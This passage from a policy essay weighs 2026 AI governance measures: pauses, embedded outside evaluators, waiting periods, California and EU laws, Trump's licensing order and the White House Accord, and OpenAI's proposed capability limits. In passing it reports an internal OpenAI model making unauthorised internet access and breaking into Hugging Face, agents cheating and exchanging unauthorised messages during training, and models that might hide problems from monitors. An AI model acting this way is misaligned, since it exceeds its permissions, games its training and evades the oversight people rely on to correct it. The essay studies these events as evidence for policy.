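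No leading company has paused for a year while its rivals kept going, but such a pause would be far more informative. If the first kind of company would do that 60% of the time and the second kind 2% of the time, seeing it should make you 97% confident that the company is the first kind.

The incidents were also minor compared with the danger that Coxon and Hubinger described. Each time, people noticed the problem while they could still switch the model off, but a more capable system might hide the problem until it was too late to pause. So the stops of 2026 can't show that reform would work against a system able to cause extinction. They also can't show that a long global halt would last, since each stop covered only part of a company's work and none required a rival to stop.

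### Evaluators with a desk in the building

After the July incident, OpenAI let three outside investigators work at its offices for a total of six days. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says they focused on one week in July. The visit was short for an incident that had been building since May, but outsiders rarely get such close access to an unreleased model.

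The arrangement has since become more regular. Anthropic committed in September to giving outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, and Amodei wrote in November that the evaluators had started work. That month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organisations that would examine its models and safeguards. OpenAI's rules for them cover conflicts of interest, disputes, cooling-off periods and what they may publish.

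Evaluators can be useful without legal power. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. OpenAI then widened its monitoring, which by November covered all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

Karpf is skeptical of the general idea of embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf answers that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose enormous fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earn as much, he says, the money will come from people with a stake in the company. He thinks the result would resemble the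 relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the company collapsed in 2001.

A cooling-off period might stop an evaluator from moving straight to the company, which meets part of the objection, but it doesn't give the evaluator any authority. METR could publish its findings, but it couldn't have ordered OpenAI to fix anything, and OpenAI could have refused to let it in. Karpf's complaint is an argument for compulsory evaluation, and Amodei agrees that governments should require it. They differ more about whether the industry should help write the rules. Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

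### Waiting before a model builds its successor

Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before a new model helps to build the next, but only Anthropic can enforce that promise. Amodei proposes legislation requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would bind its competitors too. Even if neither delays the most dangerous systems by much, a waiting period gives people time to discover what a new model does before they rely on it.

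The Hugging Face incident gives a rough idea of how long that might take. OpenAI began a proper investigation 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access, so a 60-day wait would just have covered it, but a 14-day wait would not. Better monitoring has since made detection much faster, at least for models that don't hide what they are doing, but even 90 days may be too short for models that do.

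In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic favoured a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories near the frontier, in more than one country, agreed to stop under the same conditions. So far Anthropic has restrained itself alone when it had little to lose, but has wanted other laboratories to join it in larger sacrifices. That is reasonable for a firm in a race, and it is also why people who want long delays don't expect firms to bring them about.

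### Laws in California and Europe

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is one of two laws that already impose duties a company cannot simply drop. It took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the $30 billion or more that OpenAI was reportedly seeking from investors in September.

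The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, including testing the models and reducing "systemic" risks. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order the company to take a model off the European market.

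These laws have already changed how companies document their work. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit the two sets of rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating.

Both laws deal mainly with finished products, and this is their weakness. OpenAI applies its framework to models it has released, but only in some cases to models it uses internally, where the risk is that a model might get around human oversight. The model behind the July break-in was internal. Neither law makes a company ask permission before a training run, so a company could still build a dangerous system and keep it in the laboratory. Defenders of a halt think the greatest danger lies there.

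The United States still has no mandatory national framework, which Scribner attributed in September partly to politics moving much more slowly than AI. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory safety rules that depend on how capable a model is, and it has endorsed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors. This is some evidence that companies will accept binding rules, although standards for auditors would restrict OpenAI much less than a limit on what it may build.

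### A voluntary review and a compulsory order

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Seventeen months later he signed an order whose main mechanism, according to PPC Land, is a voluntary review of frontier models before release. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the new policy but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026). EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists reducing burdensome regulation among the order's other aims.

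Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the models returned on 1 July, and that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Although the June order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement, the article concludes that the country has a licensing system in practice.

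This is the clearest case so far of anyone compelling an AI company to stop something. The government needed neither a new law nor the company's consent, and it acted less than two weeks after announcing a voluntary scheme. The case counts against the claim that no government could control the leading laboratories. It supports reform and a halt about equally, because an official who can withdraw a model could in principle also be given the power to forbid a training run.

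But officials can misuse their power when the rules aren't published. In early November, the administration was still withholding details of the review, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders can't tell which dangers officials look for, or whether they treat every company alike. Unequal treatment is a particular concern because many of Trump's supporters hate Amodei. Companies that don't know the standard can't design their models to meet it, and the public can't tell whether a released model passed a serious test. People who fear that a halt would give governments too much power have the same reason to worry about secret licensing.

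### The White House Accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI of every kind. The companies agreed to one page of commitments that Trump called "morally binding". These include "four layers of controls and auditing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president spoke of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

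The Accord set no deadlines at first. Trump then created a task force to oversee AI policy, whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In early December, the task force agreed on a timetable with the companies. By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published schedule for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls in place and should "aim" to hold a meeting of independent board members to review its compliance.

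The controls are at least relevant to the July incident. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying they should ensure that models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which describes the incident fairly well. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could keep its pledge by hiring an auditor on 31 December and still have no findings about its models a year later.

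Amodei called the Accord "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said it meant that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, so it could become the basis for stronger rules, but the companies could also cite it to argue that no law is necessary. The outcome will be better evidence about reform than the signing was. In early December, the first deadlines had not yet passed.

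### Slowing down together

The same day, Basu reports, OpenAI presented a range of products that make AI more independent, including a personal assistant, while its most advanced training was still paused. The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. In a leaked prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Both companies acknowledged the danger in writing but continued to pursue growth, although Altman said OpenAI would postpone its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

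Safety work also takes chips that a company could use for training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's monitoring requires 20% extra computing power. With the same number of chips, a company that monitors this way could do about 17% less training than a competitor that doesn't. A rule requiring every company to monitor would remove this disadvantage.

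Companies could also agree among themselves to pause. At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed arranging a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) thought agreement might be hard to reach, and noted that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A company in that position gives up a little less by slowing down, which justifies some scepticism about its motives but hardly justifies refusing the offer.

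A bigger obstacle is competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. On 18 September, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had already warned that some useful coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he asked for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety. Altman said safety work needn't wait for one.

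The lawsuit may fail, since several people can support the same policy in public without having made a deal. But it could still make companies more cautious about talking to each other. Rivals in an assurance game need to trust one another, which is hard if their lawyers tell them not to talk. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that set the pace of AI development would avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring. The dispute therefore strengthens the case for public rules over private ones, whether those rules slow AI or halt it.

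### Limits on how capable AI may become

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

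OpenAI's proposal is a conditional pause for the whole industry, and it goes further than anything the company had offered before. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) says the first check would be on how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI hasn't fixed the threshold or said how a developer would pass. In a September post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI had written that safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but admitted that making the evidence as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power is still an aspiration. If a company may pass a limit by showing adequate safeguards, the limit's strictness depends on who decides what is adequate, and nobody has yet been given that job.

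Laboratories would also need a common measure of capability. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p).

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely words. A better model has a lower score. Unlike the cap on computing power in MIRI's draft treaty, perplexity lets inspectors see when a more efficient training method has produced a better model with the same computing power.

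Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. A company could train a model to predict the test passages badly while leaving its other abilities intact. A model can also become much better at long tasks without getting better at guessing the next word.

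Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised messages between agents became more common during a training run used to develop the model that attacked Hugging Face, and that the training rewarded some of the cheating. A badly chosen limit could therefore push companies towards the kind of training that went wrong in July.
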